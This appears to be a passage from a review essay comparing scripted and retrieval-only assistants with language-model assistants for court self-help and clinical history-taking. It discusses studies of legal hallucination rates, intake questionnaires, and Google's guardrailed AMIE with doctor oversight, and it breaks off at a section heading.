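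The court still had to prepare approved text even though it used a language model. In a second *Chatbots for justice* article, Runyon (2025) describes a team of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and says that such a project commonly takes about 30% of each member's time. At that rate, six people would spend 27 person-months over 15 months. In contrast, the developers of Beagle+, a similar chatbot in British Columbia, paid OpenAI no more than $75 a month. A retrieval-only assistant would need much of the same legal review, and the Alaska team had already prepared question-and-answer pairs that such an assistant could have displayed.

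### Error rates with retrieval

In 2023, several companies claimed that retrieval had solved the problem of false answers in their legal research tools. One promised "hallucination-free" citations. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that the companies hadn't backed up these claims or defined "hallucination" precisely.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval-based tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, which was less often than GPT-4 without a legal database but far more often than the advertising suggested.

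Their definition covers both invented sources and real sources cited for claims they don't support. Magesh and colleagues (2025) recall in the journal version that a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Retrieval should make invented sources much rarer, because the model has real documents to cite, but it does less to stop the model from misusing a real one. Suppose a court webpage says that heirs can use a short form for estates below a certain value, and the assistant tells a user that she can use the short form but omits the limit. She could discover an invented case by searching for it, but here the link opens a genuine court page about the right form, and she would have to read it closely to spot the mistake.

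The tools in that study are now old, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study's figures. But it also reports that a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. This single case shows that retrieval hadn't eliminated the risk of errors, but not how often they occur.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems, each of which paired one of two search methods with one of four language models. The search methods were BM25, which looks for shared words, and E5, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. The 317 questions came from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) and covered the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The researchers split each answer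 into separate factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it.

These are the results for four of the systems on the GDPR questions:

| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
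| Llama 3 8B with E5 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

GPT-5 with BM25 got half as many of its claims wrong as GPT-4 with E5, yet the same share of their answers contained an error. The reason is length. If a system gets each claim wrong with probability *r*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This gives 24% for GPT-5 with BM25 and 19% for GPT-4 with E5, both close to the real figure of 20.1%. A court that wants fewer wrong answers should therefore ask for shorter ones, though a short answer can leave out an important exception.

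Switching GPT-5's search method from BM25 to E5 also raised its share of faulty answers from 20.1% to 36.2%, but lowered the share containing a claim that the evidence flatly contradicted from 10.7% to 5.3%. Which method is safer therefore depends on which kind of error worries the court more.

On the civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 had the study's lowest overall hallucination rate, 8.3%. But Das and colleagues give a stricter rate, counting only contradicted claims, of 16.6% for the same system. Contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated ones, so the stricter rate can't be higher if both use the same judgements. The two measures may have compared the claims with different texts. Whatever the reason, 8.3% probably understates how often the system hallucinates.

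Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's or a civil officer's. This is a problem for self-help tools, whose users are mostly not experts. The systems also did badly on questions with a false premise, especially in a separate set of 142 that legal experts wrote by hand. A tenant might ask, "My landlord changed the locks, so how long do I have to collect my things?" She assumes that the lockout was legal. A helpful answer would start with whether it was, but a system that looks up rules on abandoned belongings may answer the question as asked.

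The drop in error rates from 17–33% in 2024 to 8–20% for the best system in 2026 very likely reflects some progress, and models newer than GPT-5 should do better still. But the two studies can't show how fast error rates are falling, because they used different laws, questions and definitions, and one tested commercial products while the other tested systems that researchers had assembled. They suggest that a good system with retrieval could still make a mistake in one answer out of every five or ten, though many of these mistakes would be minor.

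Developers' figures are more optimistic. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+'s accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when its developers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o. Runyon, writing in the same month, gives its accuracy in legal conversations as 99%. Later refinements or different ways of counting might explain the gap. Beagle+ had served more than 65,500 people by then. If each had one legal conversation, about 655 conversations would be faulty at 99% accuracy and about 6,550 at 90%.

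### Showing the approved answer unchanged

A retrieval-only assistant doesn't write its own answers, so it can't make an inaccurate inference in them, but it can still match a question with the wrong answer. The longer AVA test list includes both "How do I sell my mom's house?" and "How do I sell my dead mom's house?" They differ by one word, and matching software would probably give them very similar scores. But if the mother is alive, probate is the wrong procedure, and an assistant on a probate website would probably answer as if she had died. A fixed question, "Has the owner of the house died?", would settle this if the designer thought to include it.

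An assistant can also retrieve text that covers the right problem but the wrong stage of the legal process. LawDroid (2026) gives the example of a tenant who has just received a notice from her landlord and gets information about appealing an eviction judgment. The company proposes A2JRAG, which estimates what stage a person has reached and searches for text that suits it. The first demonstration covers evictions in North Carolina. The idea seems sensible, though a scripted assistant could do much the same by asking "Has a judge made a decision yet?" before it searches. For tenants who know the answer, asking would be more reliable than estimating, but some won't know whether the paper they received came from a judge.

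Approved text also goes out of date. Thomson Reuters describes EVA, a chatbot for court staff that gave inaccurate answers because its stored procedures were old. The team fixed this by introducing regular reviews. A language model that relies on an old page will usually repeat the page's mistakes, so both designs have this problem. Beagle+ reduces it by scanning legal websites every night for changes, but its answers may then rely on text that none of its reviewers has checked. AVA's curated collection avoids unchecked text, but someone has to notice when the law changes.

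Finally, the assistant may find no match good enough to show. How often this happens depends on how high the designer sets the matching threshold. Suppose 100 people each ask a question, and the best match is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. Right matches tend to score higher, but some wrong ones score well too. With invented but plausible scores, three thresholds might give these results:

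| Threshold | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 12 | 10 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.8 gives 20 more people the right answer and 4 more people a wrong one. Going on to 0.7 helps only 8 more and misleads 7. Let a wrong answer do *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and count no answer as zero. The first change is worthwhile if

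20 > 4k, or k < 5

and the second if

8 > 7k, or k < 1.14 (approximately)

A wrong answer about a court deadline can easily do more harm than a right one does good, so a threshold of 0.7 is hard to defend here. The choice between 0.8 and 0.9 is less clear and depends partly on what happens to people who get no answer. If the screen gives them the number of a helpline that someone answers, counting a refusal as zero is about right. If they have nowhere else to go, a refusal harms them, and the threshold should be lower.

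A court that looks only at accuracy can miss this trade-off. At a threshold of 0.9, the assistant is right in 50 of the 51 answers it shows (98%), but nearly half of its users get no answer. At 0.7, only 87% of the answers it shows are right, but it helps 28 more people. A court should therefore ask a supplier for the refusal rate as well as the accuracy.

The same choice arises with retrieval-augmented generation. Runyon lists relevancy scoring, automated checks of answers against their sources, and regular human review of samples among the ways to limit hallucinations. A high relevancy score means only that the system has probably found the right page, and the model can still misstate the page's content.

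Direct comparisons of the two designs on the same legal content are hard to find. One could come from the Litigant Portal, a tool for people without lawyers that the non-profit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Frank (2026) explains in *A Summer of Site Visits* that users can either follow a step-by-step path of buttons or choose an AI assistant that works from the same court-provided content. The button path is templated, so it has no matching threshold, but it does show what fixed wording can do. It would be valuable for the courts to record how many people on each path end up with the right form, but they would need to assign people to a path at random, because those who choose the assistant may have more complicated problems.

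### Whether users can spot a bad answer

AVA's main safeguard after release is that users are supposed to follow the links and check its answers. It is largely unknown whether lay people can do this. The participants in *Objection Overruled!* could tell a language model's advice from a lawyer's, but that is a different skill from telling whether advice is correct. No study seems to have given lay people a mixture of right and wrong legal answers, with links to the sources, and measured how many of the wrong ones they caught. That experiment would be cheap to run and would measure their ability to check answers far better than asking whether they trust the tool.

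Meanwhile, people are relying on chatbots. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that they also use them to check their lawyers' work. A client who does this is treating the chatbot as more reliable than the lawyer, or at least as a useful second opinion. She may be right, but if the two disagree, she needs legal knowledge to tell which is wrong.

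Links probably help careful readers check an answer and may reassure everyone else. Someone who can find the relevant exception on a court webpage and apply it to her own family has less need of AVA. A retrieval-only assistant makes checking easier because the answer is the approved text. The user only has to decide whether it fits her situation, though this is still hard if she doesn't know which facts matter.

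A court's name on the screen may also make users less likely to check the answers they get. Frank describes planning how each court's name and branding will appear on the Litigant Portal, so that people know the tool comes from their court. This helps people avoid scams, but on the AI assistant's side of the portal, the court's name will appear above text that nobody at the court has read.

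## Questionnaires and language models in clinical history-taking

Doctors take a patient's history by asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medication, family and habits. Some clinics collect part of it before the appointment, using a form or a nurse, which leaves the doctor more time for everything else. Software can also collect it without giving advice, unlike an assistant that answers questions about probate. The obvious danger is that the record will omit something, such as a medicine the patient takes.

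### The walk-in clinic study

*A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef et al., 2025) compared three interviewers at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. The researchers told all 45 patients that a chatbot would ask about their health. Thirteen patients got a questionnaire that asked 15 questions in a set order and never followed up. Sixteen got GPT-4, which had the same 15 questions and could reword, reorder, skip or add to them. The other 16 typed to a hidden clinician, who had the same instructions as GPT-4.

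The researchers couldn't know what a complete answer would have been, so they judged whether each reply was clear, gave enough detail, added something new and addressed the question. They called an answer satisfactory if it met all four criteria, either initially or after a follow-up.

| Interviewer | Satisfactory at first | Satisfactory after follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | 79.7% | 79.7% |
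| GPT-4 | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Hidden clinician | 84.9% | 92.1% |

Only the final difference between the questionnaire and the clinician was clearly significant (p < 0.01). The differences between the questionnaire and GPT-4 (p = 0.085) and between GPT-4 and the clinician could more easily be due to chance. Even the significant result may look stronger than it is, because the test appears to treat every exchange as independent. The questionnaire's 198 exchanges came from only 13 people, and one patient who answers everything in a word or two can produce many poor answers.

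The groups may also have differed from the start. *Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) had already reported on 33 walk-in patients who typed to GPT-4 or a hidden clinician in summer 2023. The 16 GPT-4 users have the same mix of sexes, ages and education in both papers, so the later study probably reused their conversations and added the questionnaire group. According to the 2025 paper, patients were randomly assigned to the three interviewers, but if the questionnaire group was added later, its patients were not randomly assigned.

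The results for single questions are more useful for a designer than the totals, although each group is so small that one patient moves a figure by six to eight points. These are final percentages of satisfactory answers:

| Question | Questionnaire | GPT-4 | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Past surgery | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Chronic conditions | 92.3% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
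| Family medical history | 80.8% | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Tobacco, alcohol or drugs | 61.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Current medication | 53.8% | 93.8% | 81.3% |

The questionnaire did as well as any other interviewer on allergies and past surgery but much worse on medication, although all three were yes-or-no questions ("Do you have any allergies?", "Are you currently taking any medications?"). A likely reason is that only a "no" fully answers such a question, and more patients probably took some medicine than had an allergy. A templated system would have a branch that asks "Which ones?" after a "yes". This questionnaire had no branches, so its medication score is evidence against a bare list of questions but not against scripts in general.

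The scoring also made the questionnaire look somewhat worse than it was. One patient gave "Ear pain" as the reason for the visit, then answered the next question, about symptoms, with "I am having ear pain". This counted against the questionnaire because it added nothing new, even though the record already included the ear pain. GPT-4 avoided this problem by using earlier answers. It asked a patient with an insect bite what symptoms they had "due to this insect bite", and the patient listed four. A template with a blank for the patient's own words could do the same. Both methods would treat an insect as the cause, which the patient believed but no doctor had confirmed.

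### Follow-up questions

GPT-4 was instructed to follow up whenever an answer was vague, but it followed up only 8 of 37 poor answers, while the clinicians followed up 22 of 41. Follow-ups nearly always produced a satisfactory answer, so the main problem was that GPT-4 followed up too rarely. The clinicians also asked 26 further questions after answers that were already good enough, and GPT-4 did this once. For example, one clinician asked a patient with back pain whether it hurt at rest as well as when standing.

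GPT-4 was worst at dealing with unclear answers. It followed up 8 of the 26 answers that lacked detail but only 1 of the 20 that were ambiguous, whereas the clinicians followed up 15 of 19 and 9 of 15 respectively. Ambiguous answers are probably more dangerous because they can look complete, whereas a doctor who reads "yes" under medication can see that something is missing.

One patient came in with brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident, then mentioned body pain, depression and anxiety. GPT-4 asked how much discomfort "these symptoms" caused on a scale of 1 to 10, and the patient typed "6". It asked how long the patches and the balance problem had lasted, and the patient typed "2 years". The doctor can't tell which symptom rates a 6, or whether the balance problem has lasted two years. A clinician whose patient had several complaints proposed going through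 them one by one. Software could do that by rule, asking for a list of complaints and then repeating the same questions for each.

GPT-4 also followed up inconsistently. Two patients answered "yes" when it asked about a personal or family history of mental illness. It asked one for more detail, and the patient reported depression, anxiety and BPD. It thanked the other and moved on, whereas a branching rule would have handled both answers the same way.

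Patients caused some omissions themselves. One patient interviewed for Li and colleagues' earlier paper had kept answers short because a chatbot might not cope with detail, and said "maybe I was holding back". This patient had actually been typing to a clinician, so better questions wouldn't have solved the problem, though telling the patient at the start how much detail to give might have. Another patient said GPT-4 had asked whether there was anything more to add and then "moved on quickly". GPT-4 sometimes combined that question with one on a new topic, although it had been instructed to ask one question at a time.

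### The Kyoto simulation

In August 2026, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues at Kyoto University published *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, a comparison with a commercial scripted tool. They prepared 66 primary care cases, mostly from textbooks. Six volunteers without medical training played the patients from scripts, and each played one set of 11 cases with all five interviewers.

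One interviewer was Ubie, a Japanese symptom checker that asks multiple-choice questions and follows branching rules. The other four used Qwen3-14B, a small open-source language model, with either minimal or detailed instructions and with reasoning switched on or off. The minimal instructions were to interview the patient, ask one question at a time and stop when appropriate, while the detailed ones set out a full order of topics based on textbooks. With reasoning on, the model generates intermediate steps, which the patient doesn't see, before each question.

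Doctors made a checklist of the relevant facts in each case, and three others marked which ones each interviewer had drawn out. Coverage is then

coverage = facts drawn out / facts on the checklist

| Interviewer | Overall | Present complaint | Past illnesses | Family history | Social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, reasoning | 72.3% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 98.2% | 45.3% |
| Detailed instructions, no reasoning | 59.8% | 77.3% | 36.0% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
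| Minimal instructions, reasoning | 60.5% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% | 19.3% |
| Minimal instructions, no reasoning | 54.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Ubie (scripted) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 94.7% | 3.6% | 11.4% |

The model with detailed instructions and reasoning did significantly better overall than every other interviewer. With minimal instructions and no reasoning, the model did not differ significantly from Ubie, so replacing the rules with a language model achieved little by itself. Reasoning also helped more when the instructions were detailed, adding 12.5 points compared with 6.5 when they were minimal.

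The family history column shows two very different kinds of omission. The detailed instructions told the model to ask about family history near the end, but the researchers cut off every conversation after 15 turns without telling the model about this limit. When run without reasoning, the model tended to stay on the patient's symptoms and hardly ever reached her family history. A compulsory question about family history in the middle of the interview would have solved this.

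Ubie's 3.6% probably has a simpler cause, which is that its designers didn't include the question for most complaints. That is a serious gap in a full history, but a doctor could find it by reading the script or trying the tool a few times. The 58.9% from the model with minimal instructions and reasoning is much harder to notice. If each interview had that chance of covering family history, a clinic that ran three test interviews would see it covered every time with probability

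0.589³ ≈ 20%

and might conclude that the model always asks.

This comparison is weaker evidence about scripts than the totals suggest. Ubie is a symptom checker with its own stopping rules and wasn't designed to take full histories. The doctors who rated the transcripts weren't blinded, because they could recognise Ubie's by the multiple-choice format. A templated form written to cover the same topics as the detailed instructions would have been a fairer comparison.

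The detailed instructions may also have had an advantage because they drew partly on *The Patient History*, a textbook that supplied some of the cases. The instructions and the checklists therefore partly reflect the same idea of a good interview. However, the instructions limited social history to smoking and alcohol, which helps explain the low score in that category.

Actors are also easier to interview than patients. The volunteers knew their whole case and answered "unknown" when the script didn't cover a question, whereas a real patient may forget an operation or be embarrassed about drinking.

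### Approved questions in a flexible order

A system can adapt to the patient by choosing among prewritten questions instead of composing its own. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) collected 655 questions that clinicians had written for psychiatric intake and had GPT-4o choose which one to ask next. They compared this retrieval-only system with a fixed form that asked such questions in a sensible clinical order. Each interviewer could ask up to 20 questions to establish ten yes/no facts about a simulated patient.

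The form got 84.8% of the facts right and GPT-4o's selection got 95.4%. Questions picked at random got 51.7%, so most of the improvement over random questioning came from a good order, which a script can have. Accuracy here is the share of facts that the interview obtained, multiplied by the share of those that the software then read correctly:

fixed form: 0.855 × 0.992 ≈ 0.848

GPT-4o's selection: 0.960 × 0.994 ≈ 0.954

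Nearly all the errors were therefore omissions. The form left 14.5% of the facts unknown and got less than 1% of them wrong.

The form's accuracy fell to 59.5% with patients who were both guarded and terse, while accuracy was still 89.0% when GPT-4o selected the questions. With patients who were forthcoming, or guarded but talkative, the form's accuracy was fairly close to GPT-4o's. The form asked one question per topic and moved on even if the patient had dodged it, whereas GPT-4o could return to the topic with another approved question. A form that tried again after an evasive answer might narrow this gap.

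The test favoured GPT-4o. The researchers gave it a running list of the facts it still had to find, which the form couldn't use. The test had only four patients, all invented, and GPT-4o also played them and scored the transcripts. Still, the design is promising for a cautious clinic because it captures much of the benefit of adapting to the patient while asking only questions that a clinician has approved. The clinicians who advised Gui and colleagues wanted this restriction because a model that wrote its own questions might ask something unsafe or misleading.

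Giving a model a list of approved questions is less reliable than having code display them. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) describes tests in which models worked through medical follow-up forms with simulated patients. Some models skipped questions, changed their wording or ended the conversation before finishing the form. In Gui and colleagues' design, the model can still choose a poor question, but it can't reword it because code displays the stored text.

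### Newer models

GPT-4 and a 14-billion-parameter model are far behind current systems, so the finding that they followed up poorly might be out of date. The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models act as the doctor for simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 real patients. Each model could ask only a limited number of questions. Another AI then looked for predefined types of failure, and clinicians checked the evaluation process.

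GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for questioning technique and almost never repeated itself. It diagnosed 61.1% of cases correctly, compared with 46.2% for the much older GPT-4o, but it failed to cover past medical history in 92.8% of consultations, compared with GPT-4o's 65.6%. It may have mostly asked the questions that best distinguished one disease from another. That would be sensible for diagnosis, but a doctor who is about to prescribe needs to know about a patient's kidney disease even if it is unrelated to the patient's cough.

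The evaluator also found that each of the 12 models failed to deal with uncertain answers in about 90% or more of its consultations. A single unclear reply that the model let pass may have been enough to count, so the share of vague answers that the models ignored may be lower. The result still suggests that the weakness Li and colleagues saw in GPT-4 has persisted through several generations of models. An explicit instruction might well correct it, since detailed instructions improved the small model in Kyoto.

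A clinic also cannot judge how well a model questions patients from how well it diagnoses them. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in simulated emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. In one test, models questioned a simulated patient. In the other, they all read the same finished conversation and rated how urgent the case was. Models that did well on one test did not consistently do well on the other.

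### Failures of asking and failures of summarizing

A doctor often reads only a summary of the interview, and the summary can also leave out facts. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, separate failures of asking from failures of summarizing. A patient may not mention breathlessness if the software never asks about it. If she does mention it but the summary leaves it out, better questions won't help. Sorin and Klang cite a test in which GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency department notes and omitted relevant information from 47% of them. Li and colleagues' results apply only to asking, because a medical resident wrote the summaries that went to the doctors.

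To measure both, Sorin and Klang propose the following kind of study:

1. A researcher asks each patient a neutral question, such as "What would you like to discuss today?", and records her concerns.
2. The software interviews her without seeing that list.
3. Researchers compare the list with the conversation, the summary and the doctor's later assessment.
4. They count the patients for whom the summary omits or misdescribes a main symptom or concern.

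The main result is then

error rate = patients with a main concern missing or misdescribed / all patients

Suppose 100 patients each have one main concern. The conversation brings out 80 of these concerns, and the summary describes 72 of them correctly. The error rate is 28%, with 20 points from the questioning and 8 from the summary. Even a perfect summary would leave an error rate of 20%, so the clinic should work on the questions first.

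This measure has an important advantage over a checklist score because it counts only errors about what matters most. On the Kyoto checklist, a patient's occupation could count as much as the symptom that brought her in. Sorin and Klang would also include people who abandon the interview, whom a study of finished conversations would miss.

However, a patient's list can't include a symptom that she doesn't know is important. Sorin and Klang therefore want clinicians to judge urgency independently, and researchers to report urgent omissions separately. Anyone choosing between a script and a language model would also need separate counts of missing and misdescribed concerns, because a script that omits a question and a model that distorts an answer could have the same total but need different fixes.

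Some problems with how patients are questioned have simple remedies. Sorin and Klang describe an experiment with 20 family doctors and 224 patients, in which doctors asked about further concerns using either "something else" or "anything else". When doctors said "something else", patients left with fewer unaddressed concerns than in the doctors' earlier visits, and the visits took no longer. Li and colleagues' questionnaire asked for "anything else" twice, a wording that would be easy to change.

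People also leave out facts when they ask the questions themselves. Sorin and Klang summarize *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people fictional medical scenarios. Those who could consult a language model were no better at choosing what to do than the control group. Some participants left out relevant information, and the models sometimes misinterpreted their questions. A model can't take account of a symptom that nobody mentions, which is a good reason to have the software ask the questions, as a history-taking tool does. But the participants weren't ill and the study didn't test an interviewer, so it can't show how many of the missing facts good questions would have recovered.

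According to Sorin and Klang, clinical tests haven't yet shown whether AI interviewers, including AMIE and PreA, help doctors identify a patient's main concern more accurately.

### Omission and commission errors

Together, these studies suggest that a clinic should use code to enforce the compulsory topics and a more flexible method to decide when to ask again. Code can keep the interview open until every required topic has an answer, which would have prevented most of the missing family histories in Kyoto. It is much worse at recognising that "2 years" could refer to either of two symptoms. Clinicians were clearly better at that than GPT-4, and a current model with good instructions may be too. None of these studies tested this combination against a well-made branching form, so it is still unknown how much the flexible part adds for real patients.

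These studies provide far less evidence about commission errors, mainly because the researchers weren't looking for them. Li and colleagues chose not to score whether answers were true, reasoning that patients have little incentive to lie to a clinic and that checking would have taken up the doctors' time. Thawinwisan and colleagues left false statements and unsafe replies to future work. Their model's coverage would have gone up when it asked a patient about her family, even if it had just told her that her chest pain was harmless.

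There is a little reassuring evidence. In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 succeeded in avoiding diagnostic recommendations, which its instructions prohibited. But it spoke to only 16 patients. If a model gave forbidden advice in one conversation out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

Niu and colleagues checked treatment plans for dangerous output. GPT-5's plans avoided unsafe drugs in about 91% of cases, and those of MedGemma, a medical model, did so in 61%. These figures don't apply to a tool that only takes histories, because it doesn't prescribe.

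A history-taking tool's commission errors are likely to be subtler. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety", which presents the doctor with a diagnosis that nobody had made. The patient's answer was clear and relevant, so it could still pass Li and colleagues' test, and a checklist would show that the interview had covered the topic.

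## Clinical interviews by language models with a doctor's review

A language model that interviews patients without a script may tell them something false or harmful. Supporters of unscripted interviews propose to reduce this risk by letting the model ask any question but not give a diagnosis or advice, and by having a doctor review the result before anyone acts on it. Patients then get follow-up questions that no script contains. A bad question can still waste time or suggest an answer, but it is much less likely to hurt a patient than bad advice about chest pain.

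*Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a voice agent that interviews people about dementia symptoms. The agent produces no diagnosis, score or recommendation, so its mistakes are missed or inappropriate questions. Thirty people each spoke to the agent and later to a clinician who didn't know what the agent had learned. Core symptoms never came up at a median rate of 13.0% with the agent and 30.4% with the clinician.

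However, the clinician had less time than the agent. The agent also worked from scripts with branching rules, which specialists had written for about 30 topics and the researchers had put into its prompt. When the agent received all the scripts at once, it covered more topics in less depth. When it received them one at a time, patients said more per turn, but the agent missed some topics.

Forbidding an AI interviewer to give medical advice doesn't ensure a thorough interview. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 866 conversations in which American adults used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a medical appointment. One version had a minimal prompt that forbade diagnoses and treatment recommendations, and the others had a step-by-step workflow. Clinicians rated both kinds highly for safety,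 but they judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the minimal ones. They reviewed only completed conversations, and about 42% of users in each group stopped before the end.

### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version called guardrailed AMIE, which withholds its diagnosis until a doctor approves it. An interview goes like this:

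1. The model takes a general history and updates a summary of the case before each question.
2. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to distinguish between them.
3. It shows the patient a summary, asks her to correct it, and invites any last questions.
4. The software then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
5. A doctor reads the note and the transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

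During the first three steps, a second model checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because they didn't think instructions alone were enough to prevent such advice. Worried patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them.

The researchers tested the checker on replies that medical students had labelled, and it was right about 96% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often it misses advice. If one reply in ten contained advice, a checker that caught only 60% of it and never raised a false alarm would also be right 96% of the time. The checker also looks for only one kind of commission error and can't detect when the first model fails to ask a question it should have asked.

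To test the whole system, patient actors played each of 60 cases once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history by text without giving advice. Independent doctors then read the transcripts.

| Interviewer | Gave no advice | Definitely gave advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
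| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Doctors | 71.7% | 15% |

In the first column, AMIE differs from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by a single case. The doctors broke the rule far more often. For example, one told a pregnant patient who took epilepsy medicine that they would order blood work, before the overseeing doctor had agreed to it. But doctors normally give advice, and these doctors had no training in withholding it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of how clinicians behave in practice. It is better evidence that a model can follow the restriction. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models probably follow the restriction more reliably.

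AMIE also asked about more of the symptoms that could point to something serious. Each case had a list of ten such "red flags", and AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten. According to an automated rating, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

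### What counts as advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis of the patient or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a medicine, a test or a lifestyle change. This definition can be hard to apply. When three medical students labelled 1,309 replies from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. In the 60-case test, only one person judged whether each conversation contained advice, so another rater could have produced somewhat different percentages.

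Some replies are hard to classify. AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful, which could be a request for information or a recommendation to monitor it. A nurse practitioner explained to another patient what the diagnosis in her pathology report meant and mentioned a possible link with cancer. The patient already had the diagnosis, but the explanation was about her own case. The raters didn't class either reply as definitely advice.

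"Advice" is therefore an open-textured term, like the "good claims" that a legal aid office looks for. In guardrailed AMIE, a model has to decide whether each reply contains advice. The author of a script also has to judge borderline sentences, but can do so once, with colleagues, before any patient sees them.

A strict ban could also be dangerous. Telling a patient with crushing chest pain to go to hospital immediately is a recommendation tailored to her, so under this definition the software should leave it to the doctor, who may not read the transcript for hours. Some of the overseeing doctors wanted more options than sending a message or requesting a follow-up, including calling an ambulance. One solution is a fixed emergency message that appears whenever a patient reports certain symptoms. Doctors could approve its wording in advance, and the checker could let it through.

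### The Boston study

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. At the end of the interview, this version told patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The study therefore tested free questioning under supervision, but didn't test keeping questions separate from advice.

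A doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat was causing the patient serious distress or might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No doctor stopped a conversation.

Supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, during the chat or just after it. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said the date of a past operation was in the future.

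The date was a small error of commission. The other two remarks are more worrying because both filled gaps in how AMIE had handled a possible emergency. They also show an advantage of live supervision over later review. Patients talked to AMIE up to five days beforehand, so a doctor who first read the transcript on the day of the appointment could have asked about an emergency five days too late. But live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, which defeats much of the purpose of automating it.

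No conversation was stopped for safety reasons, but the patients were a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't have English listed as their main language, or had only a phone to chat on. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and they knew a doctor was watching. A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

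These exclusions would be hard to maintain in ordinary use. Two of the 114 patients who started had booked appointments for something else but had to leave the study when they turned out, during the chat, to want to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem. A clinic that wanted to exclude such problems would need AMIE to detect them during the conversation and hand the patient over.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was right for 55. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it made them better off. Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), makes the same point. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual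 care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a controlled comparison, to be run with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. That study is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### A new model halfway through

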